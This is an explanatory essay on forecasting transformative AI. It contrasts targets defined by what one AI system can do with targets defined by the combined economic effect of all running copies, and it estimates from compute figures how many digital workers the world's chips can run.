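# Individual-level and civilization-level thresholds in forecasting transformative AI

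## Two places to put the finishing line

People who forecast transformative AI try to estimate when artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as farming or industry did. They use surveys of experts, trends in computing power and models of economic growth. Each forecast needs a finishing line, an event that would settle whether the date was right. Some forecasters define that event by what a single AI system can do, and others by what all the world's AI systems do together.

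The economic effect of a model that does any desk job as well as a competent person depends on how many copies the world's chips can run. If they can run 1,000, the model's owner has roughly the staff of a mid-sized company. The owner would put those copies wherever they earn most, and a few offices or laboratories might do very well, but wages, employment and national output would stay much the same. If the chips can run a billion copies, about six times the workforce of the United States, it is hard to see how the market for office work, or much else in the economy, could stay as it was. The model is the same in both cases and would get the same score on any test.

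An *individual-level threshold* is a forecasting target defined by what one AI system can do, such as matching one human expert. The desk-job model crosses such a threshold the day it first runs, whether there are 1,000 copies or a billion. A *civilization-level threshold* is a target defined by the combined output or effect of all running AI systems, such as a rate of economic growth. The model almost certainly doesn't reach this kind of threshold with 1,000 copies.

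### Transformative AI and AGI

The usual meaning of "transformative AI" comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Roughly, it means AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. That is a much bigger change than most readers first imagine. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. People who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something far smaller.

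Karnofsky also gave a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and for about what people cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages.
- It can itself be the technology that drives the transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

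The entries on science and on jobs describe what systems are capable of, and neither gives a number of copies. The founding definition therefore uses both kinds of threshold, since the rough version is about an effect on civilization and much of the detailed version is about ability. Karnofsky expected that anything meeting the detailed version would quite likely meet the rough one, but noted that neither strictly implies the other. For example, a system with only 1,000 copies could meet the detailed version but not the rough one. The condition on cost makes the two versions differ a little less, because buyers would soon bid the price of so few copies far above a clerk's wage.

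Artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what a system can do. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Cotra 2026, in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*). Wikipedia's definition requires a system to match people across virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* uses "AGI" for capabilities that an AI may have and "transformative AI" for the effects it would have on humanity. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is therefore a forecast of when a system will have certain capabilities. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, under a definition with four conditions.

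AI could cross either threshold without crossing the other. Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI without AGI include a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. Such a system would speed up science enormously while lacking many ordinary human abilities. The desk-job model with 1,000 copies comes close to the reverse, a system that many people would call AGI but that transforms very little.

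In practice, writers switch between the two senses. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* (2024) treats transformative AI as AI *capable* of transforming society, so it can arrive in a laboratory, while the transformation itself depends on widespread adoption. Its companion post defines transformative AI as AI that *causes* significant and irreversible changes across all of society, so it arrives only once those changes have happened. The companion post also warns that the date of development is not the date on which society changes. A reader who takes a single year from either post still has to check which event it refers to.

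### Training once, running many times

The difference between running 1,000 copies of a model and running a billion is the amount of computing. A model is stored as a very long list of numbers called *parameters* or weights. To set them, the developer passes enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters a little each time the output is wrong. The main stage of this training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Training compute* is the one-time computation that produces the model.

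Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model, which engineers call *inference*. *Inference compute* is the computation used each time the model runs. A *copy* is one running instance, and many copies can run at once from the same weights. AI labour differs most from human labour in this respect, because a second copy needs only chips and electricity, while a second accountant takes about as long to train as the first.

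*GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a recurring one. More training compute mostly widens the range of tasks that AI can do, while more inference compute mostly adds digital workers to do them, although it can also let a given model do somewhat harder tasks. Inference already accounts for most AI compute, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), even though one training run takes far more compute than one use of the finished model.

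Language models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind these chips perform. An amount of computation is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed in *FLOP per second*.

To process one token, a model needs about two FLOP for every active parameter. The reason, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains, is that each weight in use contributes one multiplication and one addition. The word "active" is there because many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token. (The rule leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer.) A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP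 per second, so its ceiling is

$$\frac{10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second}}{2 \times 10^{11}\ \text{FLOP per token}} = 5{,}000\ \text{tokens per second.}$$

Real chips fall well short of such ceilings. The LessWrong post *How much AI inference can we do?* does the same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4 on an older chip, gets about 560 tokens per second, and calls the answer much too high. The chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the time per token as the longer of the two. One fetch can serve many requests at once, though, so operators run them in batches. A copy is therefore better pictured as one of many threads of work on shared chips than as a separate machine.

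Epoch AI fitted a calculation of this type to 111 test runs on real hardware and found that the chips did arithmetic at about 65% of their rated speed and moved data to and from memory at about 30%. On that basis, all the newest-generation Nvidia chips installed worldwide at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second running one large open model, with the low end for long inputs. Converting that output into a number of workers requires further assumptions about how much text a day's work takes.

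### How far apart the dates can be

Imagine two forecasters who agree on every technical trend. Both expect the desk-job model in 2030, and both expect the world's chips to be able to run 1,000 copies of it at that point. Both also accept Epoch AI's estimate that the world's inference capacity, for a model of fixed size, grows 3.4-fold a year. One of them is forecasting the system, and says 2030. The other is forecasting the effect, thinks that it takes a billion copies, and has to wait for a millionfold increase. If capacity multiplies by $g$ each year, the wait in years is

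$$t = \frac{\ln\left(N_{\text{needed}} / N_{\text{start}}\right)}{\ln g} = \frac{\ln 10^{6}}{\ln 3.4} \approx 11.$$

The second forecaster says 2041. A constant growth rate over eleven years is not a safe assumption, and progress in algorithms would shorten the wait. If the compute needed per copy also fell by two-thirds each year, the number of copies would grow about tenfold a year and the wait would drop to six years. The starting number of copies matters even more. With 100 million copies on the first day instead of 1,000, the wait at the original rate is under two years, and the two forecasters nearly agree. How much it matters where the line is put therefore depends on how scarce copies are on the day the system arrives, which one can try to estimate.

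Some published forecasts differ by more than eleven years, but those gaps are harder to interpret. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave even odds that "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would arrive by 2047. For "full automation of labor", the date was 2116. AI Impacts asked when machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply, and, as Convergence Analysis points out, told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Read literally, the two questions describe nearly the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording does not really support that. Some respondents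 probably took "automation" to mean a change that has already happened in workplaces, and others may not have thought carefully about the question. The 69-year gap is therefore poor evidence about how long deployment takes, though it is good evidence that wording changes the dates people give.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a more recent survey, is designed to separate AI's capabilities from their economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers surveyed 401 members of the public, 69 prominent economists, 38 forecasters with strong records of accuracy, and 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy about the US economy. The median respondent in each group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the economy to grow by 2.5% a year. The survey also asked for forecasts under rapid progress, with AI surpassing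 people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In that scenario, the experts forecast growth of around 4% a year. Many people would say that AGI had arrived by then, yet the US economy has grown at 4% before without being compared to the industrial revolution. The experts may well be underestimating what such systems would do to growth. But because the scenario specified AI's capabilities, any disagreement with their forecast is about how those capabilities would affect the economy.

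In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord complains that people use "AGI", "transformative AI" and related terms so differently that their stated timelines are hard to compare. His own forecasts are for AI capable enough to cause civilisational change, a definition that combines an ability with an effect.

Three quantities connect what one system can do to what all of them achieve. *Inference per task* is the inference compute that one system uses on one task. Models often do better when they work through a problem at length before answering, so extra compute can lift a system over an individual-level threshold, but it leaves less compute for other copies. *Copy count* is the number of copies that a given stock of chips can run at once. It depends on the chips' speed and memory, the model's size and how fast each copy has to work. *Coordination cost* is the time and compute that AI agents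 use to divide up work, communicate, check results and resolve conflicts. Because of this overhead, a billion copies may not do the work of a billion people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the number of copies an inadequate measure of effective capability, since copies working in parallel may coordinate unreliably and share the same weaknesses.

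## What different definitions require

Published definitions of advanced AI differ widely in how they treat inference per task, the number of copies and coordination overhead. Some omit all three, some fix the number of copies, and others measure only the combined result. These differences are easy to miss because most definitions compare AI with people, and a comparison with one expert is worded much like a comparison with ten thousand.

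### Targets for one system

The best-known scale for a single system comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, grade a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Performance has six levels:

| Level | Performance compared with people |
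|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Ordinary software, or people doing the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared only with adults fluent in English. A system that does only one task can rate highly as a narrow AI, as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does at Level 5. To earn a given level as a general AI, a system has to perform at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system at Level 2, "Competent AGI", comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

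Morris and colleagues deliberately judge systems by their potential, not their deployment. They argue that a definition requiring AI to have replaced a certain share of workers would bring in legal and social hurdles unrelated to the technology. This approach is sensible for classifying systems, but it leaves out how many copies of a system can run. Their scale also does not limit the inference used per task, so a model could qualify as an Expert by working for a week on each question, at a price nobody would pay.

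The levels are less exact than the percentiles suggest. Morris and colleagues offer no test of their own and decline to specify what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high. They also suggest that Competent AGI may set off rapid social change, but *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cautions that generality alone is not enough. A technology must also keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

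Other individual-level definitions differ mainly in the person they use for comparison. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult and scores systems against that standard from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a "drop-in remote worker", a system that an employer could set to work like a new remote hire, without reorganising the company around it. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of his essay series, describes the target more narrowly, as a replacement for a remote machine-learning researcher or engineer. The evaluation group METR tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, which is also a measure of one system.

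Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", based on trends in computing power and algorithms and on the improvements that turn a chatbot into an agent. The number of copies matters only in the next step of the argument, where "hundreds of millions of AGIs" automate AI research (abstract for a talk by Aschenbrenner, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Situational Awareness*, 2024). So the forecast uses an individual-level threshold, but the consequences that make it worth forecasting depend on there being many copies.

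### Targets for all systems together

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy contains the most precise civilization-level target. It defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. World output now grows by about 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in less than three years.

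The assumption about profitable use removes delays due to law, habit and distrust, but keeps the cost of computing. A system that costs a million dollars an hour to run is profitable almost nowhere, so the definition still depends, through price, on how many copies can be run. The assumption also means that nobody could determine the date from economic statistics, since the software might exist for years before people used it as widely as assumed. A forecaster who waits for official figures to show 30% growth is using a stricter target and should give a later date.

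Stating the target as a multiple of today's growth rate also solves a problem with "comparable to the industrial revolution". By the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates, the world economy more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, a bigger proportional increase than during the whole of the Industrial Revolution. A test based only on how much output grew would therefore have been passed by 1965.

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, chose a target closer to the cause of growth. PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", means AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be a single system, but Karnofsky expected a collection, with different AIs writing papers, criticising designs and judging results, and "manager" AIs assigning the work. Companies might build each of these for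 separate commercial reasons until some of them, together, could do everything in research that used to need a person, even if none of them was an AGI.

PASTA is civilization-level because it concerns what AI systems do jointly, but its definition doesn't specify how much research they must do. AI could be able to do every *kind* of research task and still do only a small share of the world's research, because there are too few copies. It could also take over so gradually, going from 90% of the work to 99% over many years, that scientific progress never visibly jumped. Karnofsky expects an explosion because PASTA systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to make more of them, so that more ideas lead to more researchers and then to more ideas. That argument depends on the amount of research AI does, so a forecaster who uses PASTA as a threshold should say whether covering every kind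 of task is enough.

### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, joined the two kinds of target in 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes "powerful AI" as a model with roughly these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.
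- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at about 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately, or together as people would.

Amodei's summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition fixes quality, number and speed, and by assuming that copies collaborate as people do, it quietly fixes coordination cost too. (The AI Futures Project's "superhuman coder" also combines skill, number and speed, but only for programming.)

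The ranges are wide. One million copies at 10 times human speed do as much thinking as 10 million people, and five million copies at 100 times human speed do as much as 500 million. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats the definition and asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

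Amodei's definition of powerful AI describes an input to the economy rather than the resulting output. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and it lists several things that would limit what the AI could achieve: experiments take time, data are scarce, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly.

### Speed, number, quality and services

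In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already separated the three advantages that Amodei combines. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance across many general fields far exceeds that of any current thinking system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees.

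Speed and quality can belong to a single system, while the collective form is by definition a population. For some purposes speed and number are interchangeable, since one mind at a thousand times human speed and a thousand minds at normal speed do the same amount of thinking in a day. The fast mind is better at work where each step depends on the last, and it doesn't need to coordinate with others. Quality is harder to replace. For example, no number of chimpanzees could prove a theorem. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could, given time, build the other two, so the distinction matters most for what happens soon after the first one arrives.

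Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that general ability doesn't have to belong to a single system. Drexler describes a growing set of AI services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating, designing a part or checking code. Some services develop new ones, so the set as a whole can come to do almost anything, though no single service is a general agent with goals of its own. If AI develops this way, the question of when one system will match a person at everything might have no useful answer, or the date might come long after AI has changed the world. PASTA allows for such a future, but Levels of AGI does so only if the whole set of services counts as a single system.

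### Beating tens of thousands of experts

The problem of what counts as one system also arises in *From AGI to ASI*, a more recent Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). They use "AGI" for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is Competent AGI on the earlier scale. For artificial superintelligence (ASI), they compare the system with organisations instead of individuals, and it has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. Their example is a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The ASI should also take at most a tenth of the time.

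One reason to use a collective benchmark is that an ASI may itself be a collective of millions of instances. It would be odd to compare such a system with one person, and hard to say where one instance ends and the collective begins. That boundary doesn't matter if the benchmark is high enough, because a system that outperforms an entire research field is superintelligent whether it consists of one instance or millions.

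People with better tools and textbooks can do more, so a definition relative to what humans can do gets harder to meet as technology improves. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task, which would make superintelligence impossible by definition. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by limiting their hypothetical experts' time and restricting them to technology from 2010, before modern AI.

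They also considered defining ASI as a system that does as well alone as with a large group of people helping. They rejected this "human obsolescence" definition partly because it sets a higher bar, potentially much higher if people can use AI to amplify what they do. They also worried that it invites a misreading, since such a system would still need people to direct it towards results that people want.

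The benchmark of 20,000 experts working for ten years amounts to 200,000 person-years. A million copies of a competent model, running at human speed, would put in five times that in a single year. If AGI falls short of ASI in practice, the reason might therefore be that the copies lack expertise or work together less well than the experts, rather than that they do too little work. Genewein and colleagues generously assume that the human group is well coordinated. The definition also concerns one problem at a time, so an ASI that took on a single project each year would meet it but might leave world output almost unchanged.

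A definition can compare an AI system to a group of people without requiring it to do as much work as the group. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. No single person can do this, so the comparison is with the combined intelligence of large groups of top experts. But the system only has to match the group's range of knowledge. One copy could be as good a surgeon, lawyer and physicist as anyone alive while treating only one patient at a time.

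### Four test cases

Four imaginary cases show how far apart these definitions are.

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that outperforms every living person at any desk job. It works at human speed and uses all the computing power its owner has, so there is only one copy. It is an ASI on the scale of Morris and colleagues and, on ability alone, a drop-in remote worker, but it adds only the equivalent of one very good employee to the world economy. It could do any research task, so it has the range of abilities PASTA requires, but it can't do the required amount of research. It almost certainly isn't an ASI by the newer DeepMind definition. It might beat 20,000 experts to a mathematical proof, but much of what large organisations do, such as checking millions of medical records, is too much work for one worker.

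In the case of *a billion mediocre copies*, each copy does most office work a little worse than the median professional, none can do original research, and working together gives them no new abilities. They fail Level 2, although many employers would gladly use them for undemanding jobs. Whether they meet a growth target depends on the multiple the target requires. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* classified about 34% of the tasks in American jobs as doable remotely. It then estimated the effect of increasing the number of remote workers 100- to 1,000-fold, which would take tens of billions of digital workers. US output would double on pessimistic assumptions and grow more than tenfold on optimistic ones. Over a decade, that is annual growth of a little over 7% or a little over 25%.

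Those workers are competent, there are tens of billions of them, and the economy is only America's. A billion mediocre copies spread around the world would probably increase the growth rate by much less than tenfold, though they could plausibly double it for some years. They would still put a great many people out of work.

Suppose ten thousand copies of an AI system, each slightly below the median professional, work together so well that they outperform any human organisation in any field. This group is a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and it meets the DeepMind definition of ASI by design. On the Levels of AGI scale, one copy is below Level 2 and the group is at Level 5, but the scale doesn't specify which of them is "the system". Amodei allows powerful AI to consist of several interacting models, so the group could count as a single genius, but his definition would then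 require millions of such groups. The effect on growth would also depend on how many groups the world's chips could run.

Convergence Analysis gives narrow AI that revolutionises energy production and ends scarcity as one example of transformative AI without advanced AGI. Suppose a handful of such systems, for energy, materials and medicine, made the world economy grow at 30% a year while people still did most jobs and directed research. Whether anything could speed up growth that much is a separate question. This would be transformative AI under the growth definition, but it would not meet any of the other definitions here. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude systems like AlphaFold from their definition of ASI.

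| Definition | Applies to | One brilliant system | A billion mediocre copies | A group that outdoes its members | Narrow systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, Level 2 or higher | One system | Yes | No | Only if the group counts as one system | No |
| Drop-in remote worker | One system | Yes, if cost is ignored | Only for undemanding jobs | Only if the group counts as one worker | No |
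| World growth at ten times today's rate | All systems | No | Probably not | With enough groups | Yes |
| PASTA | All systems | In kind, not in amount | No | In kind; in amount with enough groups | No |
| Country of geniuses | Both | No | No | Only with millions of fast groups | No |
| ASI, as in *From AGI to ASI* | One system, which may be a population | Probably not | No | Yes | No |

No case meets every definition. The brilliant system does best on individual-level targets and the narrow systems do best on growth, so a survey covering only one kind of target would miss the other case. The group is the hardest to classify and the closest to how developers already use AI, with many agents working on parts of one job.

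### Transformation without faster growth

The growth definition includes the narrow systems, but it misses ways AI could change the world profoundly without making the economy grow faster. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) lists many such changes. AI could alter how people find information and make decisions, centralise control of armies, or shift power between states and companies. People might come to see some AI systems as having moral standing. Convergence Analysis adds a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals and stay in power, and a malicious actor who uses AI to develop a virus that kills nearly everyone, which would make output collapse. At 1% annual growth, the world economy would be only about four and a half times larger after 150 years, but AI could have permanently locked in one group's values by then.

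Defenders of the growth definition can grant most of this. Cotra acknowledges in a footnote to the forecast that AI could be transformative even if growth doesn't behave as described. Growth is a proxy for the size of the change, with the great advantage that people can measure it. Karnofsky's simpler wording, AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", covers dictatorships and pandemics, but two forecasters might never agree on whether AI had met it.

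A better reply is that the definition concerns what software *would* do to growth if people used it wherever it was profitable. An AI that could run a country or design a new virus unaided could probably also do a great deal of ordinary scientific and administrative work. If it could do enough of that work cheaply enough, it would count as transformative even if its owner used it only for repression. This reply covers the most capable systems but not narrow ones, such as software that recognises faces and reads private messages, which could keep a regime in power for generations yet add almost nothing to output however people used it.

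People who worry mainly about power or catastrophe therefore need a separate target for those outcomes, even if it is harder to measure. Forethought argues that the order of the changes matters too, because earlier changes affect who holds power and which tools people have when later ones arrive. It also argues that knowing which transformations will come early would be at least as useful for making decisions as knowing when AGI will arrive.

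## From chips to a number of workers

Whether a system crosses a civilization-level threshold depends on how many copies of it the world can run. Forecasters estimate that number by division:

$$\text{copy count} = \frac{\text{available inference compute}}{\text{compute that one human-equivalent worker needs}}$$

The top of the fraction mostly comes from counting chips. The bottom is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to replace a person. A *human-equivalent worker* is the amount of AI work that replaces one person's working day, on tasks that the AI can do. Forecasters have tried to estimate how much computation that requires from the speed at which people produce words, from the computing power of the human brain, and from the number of tokens a model uses on tasks that take people a known time. For one company's chips in late 2025, the estimates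 range from about 100,000 workers to 80 million.

### Words per second

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips that trained it. Training had taken about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over roughly 115 days, so the chips were performing

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}}{115 \times 86{,}400\ \text{seconds}} \approx 3 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP per second.}$$

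OpenAI had not published the model's size, so Davidson inferred it. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token, and a common rule at the time was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute for a model with $N$ parameters is then $6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2$, which makes $N$ about 5 × 10¹¹, or 500 billion. At two FLOP per parameter, each token of output takes 10¹² FLOP, and the chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed that each copy would produce ten tokens a second, which gave 300,000 copies.

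Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, which Davidson meant as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. Aschenbrenner allowed only 100 tokens a minute for a person's inner monologue, and at that rate the same chips could run 1.8 million copies. At typing speed, around 50 words a minute, they could run 2.7 million. The choice of word rate alone changes the answer ninefold, and it's hard to say which rate is right, since much of what an office worker does never becomes words.

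A copy can also do more work than a person because chips run day and night, so 300,000 copies at human speed do as much as 900,000 people on eight-hour shifts. However, chips usually reach a smaller share of their rated speed when they run a model than when they train one, and Davidson does not adjust his figure for this.

The same calculation gives more copies for larger models. If the next model has ten times the parameters and learns from ten times the text, training takes 100 times the compute, but each token of output takes only ten times as much. Chips that can train it in the same number of days can therefore run ten times as many copies. Davidson got 3 million copies for GPT-5 this way and 30 million for GPT-6. Aschenbrenner was more optimistic, assuming that better algorithms would keep the cost of a token roughly flat as models improved. In "From AGI to Superintelligence", chapter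 II of *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents" could run once AGI exists.

### Tokens per task

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, made a more careful estimate for Epoch AI that October. They first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produces in a day, using both OpenAI's chips and its customers.

OpenAI had chips for running models with a total rated speed equal to that of around 480,000 Nvidia H100s. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 8-bit arithmetic that operators often use for inference, twice its speed at higher precision. Real inference achieves perhaps 5% to 30% of the rated speed, so all the chips together perform around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing the daily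 FLOP by the FLOP per token gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

On the customers' side, ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens. Software developers using OpenAI's programming interface might add 25% more, for a total of 20 trillion. The combined estimate had a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

That figure looks about right. Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, a little over 30 trillion a day. *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) quotes a December 2025 remark that an AI company might be generating on the order of 10 trillion.

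At Davidson's rate of ten tokens a second per copy, 19 trillion tokens a day is 22 million copies, about seven times the number Davidson extrapolated for GPT-5. The later figure is higher partly because it covers OpenAI's whole inference fleet, not one training cluster. GPT-5 was also smaller than expected. Davidson assumed it would have ten times as many active parameters as GPT-4, but if Epoch AI's guess is right, it has fewer than Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

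Epoch AI then needed a number of tokens for a human working day. People think at around 380 words a minute, by the estimate it used, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The division is simple:

$$\frac{19 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens a day}}{240{,}000\ \text{tokens per worker}} \approx 80\ \text{million workers.}$$

This treats a token from GPT-5 as worth as much as a token of human thought. To avoid that assumption, Denain and colleagues used METR's software tasks, on which people had also been timed. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day amounts to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

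The estimate combining both approaches has a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom. The median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer.

The gap between the two approaches shows how much one AI token accomplishes. Let $T$ be the tokens the model produces in a day, $h$ the tokens in a human working day, and $q$ the work that one AI token does as a fraction of what one human token does. Then

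$$\text{workers} = \frac{T \times q}{h}.$$

For METR's tasks, $q$ is between 0.03 and 0.3. A model that rambles, or makes mistakes and has to correct them, has a lower $q$ and so yields fewer workers. To adjust for this, one divides the compute that each worker needs by $q$. With $q$ at 0.1, an estimate of 80 million workers falls to 8 million. Multiplying by $q$ instead is an easy mistake, and would give 800 million. Some tasks have a $q$ above 1. For example, GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a human translator uses in thought.

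Counting only output tokens also misses some of the computation, because an agent repeatedly rereads its files and its own earlier steps. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed notes that agents on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, took in about 29 million tokens and wrote only 499,000 in an average eight-hour run. Operators can store the results of earlier reading and reuse them, which avoids much of the repeated computation but takes up memory. An estimate that ignores input will overstate how many workers the chips can run on long tasks.

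Another way to estimate the number of workers is to use prices instead of tokens. caseymilkweed estimated that $80 of model use in METR's study did about 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour. That was half the price of renting an H100 for an hour from Amazon's cloud service, so each hour of expert labour would take half an H100-hour. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had installed by the end of 2024 could then do the work of 8 million people, under 1% of the world's billion or so knowledge workers.

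The result depends heavily on the chip's rental price, though. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts one-year H100 rentals in the low $2s an hour during 2024, not $12. At $2, the same $6 pays for three H100-hours, and the world total drops to 1.3 million workers. It wouldn't drop quite that far, because the $6 includes the model company's profit as well as its computing costs.

### The brain as a yardstick

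Older forecasts compared computers with the brain. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's task performance, given the right software. One H100 is rated at about twice that speed.

The main argument counts the brain's signals. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses, and each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses every second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought that this range would plausibly cover learning too, and that the brain's other kinds of signalling would add little.

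OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per brain, that is enough for some 120,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI then calls this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million. Denain and colleagues refer to "tens of millions" of digital workers in their abstract, so the 500 may well be left over from an earlier version. The comparison is also between brains running 24 hours a day and workers on eight-hour days. If each brain ran for only eight hours a day, the same chips would support 350,000 workers, about 20 times fewer than 7 million.

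| What one working day requires | Workers from OpenAI's chips, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens (thinking speed) | 80 million |
| 800,000 to 8 million tokens (software tasks) | 2.4 to 24 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for eight hours (the brain) | 350,000 |

The remaining gap exists because a language model does very little arithmetic per word. According to the figures in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a model running on 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could produce between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens a second. A person thinks at about eight tokens a second. Counting one worker for each brain's worth of computation therefore gives each worker over a hundred times the computation that a model needs to keep pace with human thought.

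Some of that excess goes to things an office job hardly uses, such as balance and muscle control. More importantly, Carlsmith was asking how much computation would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. The report compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which might have stood with fewer.

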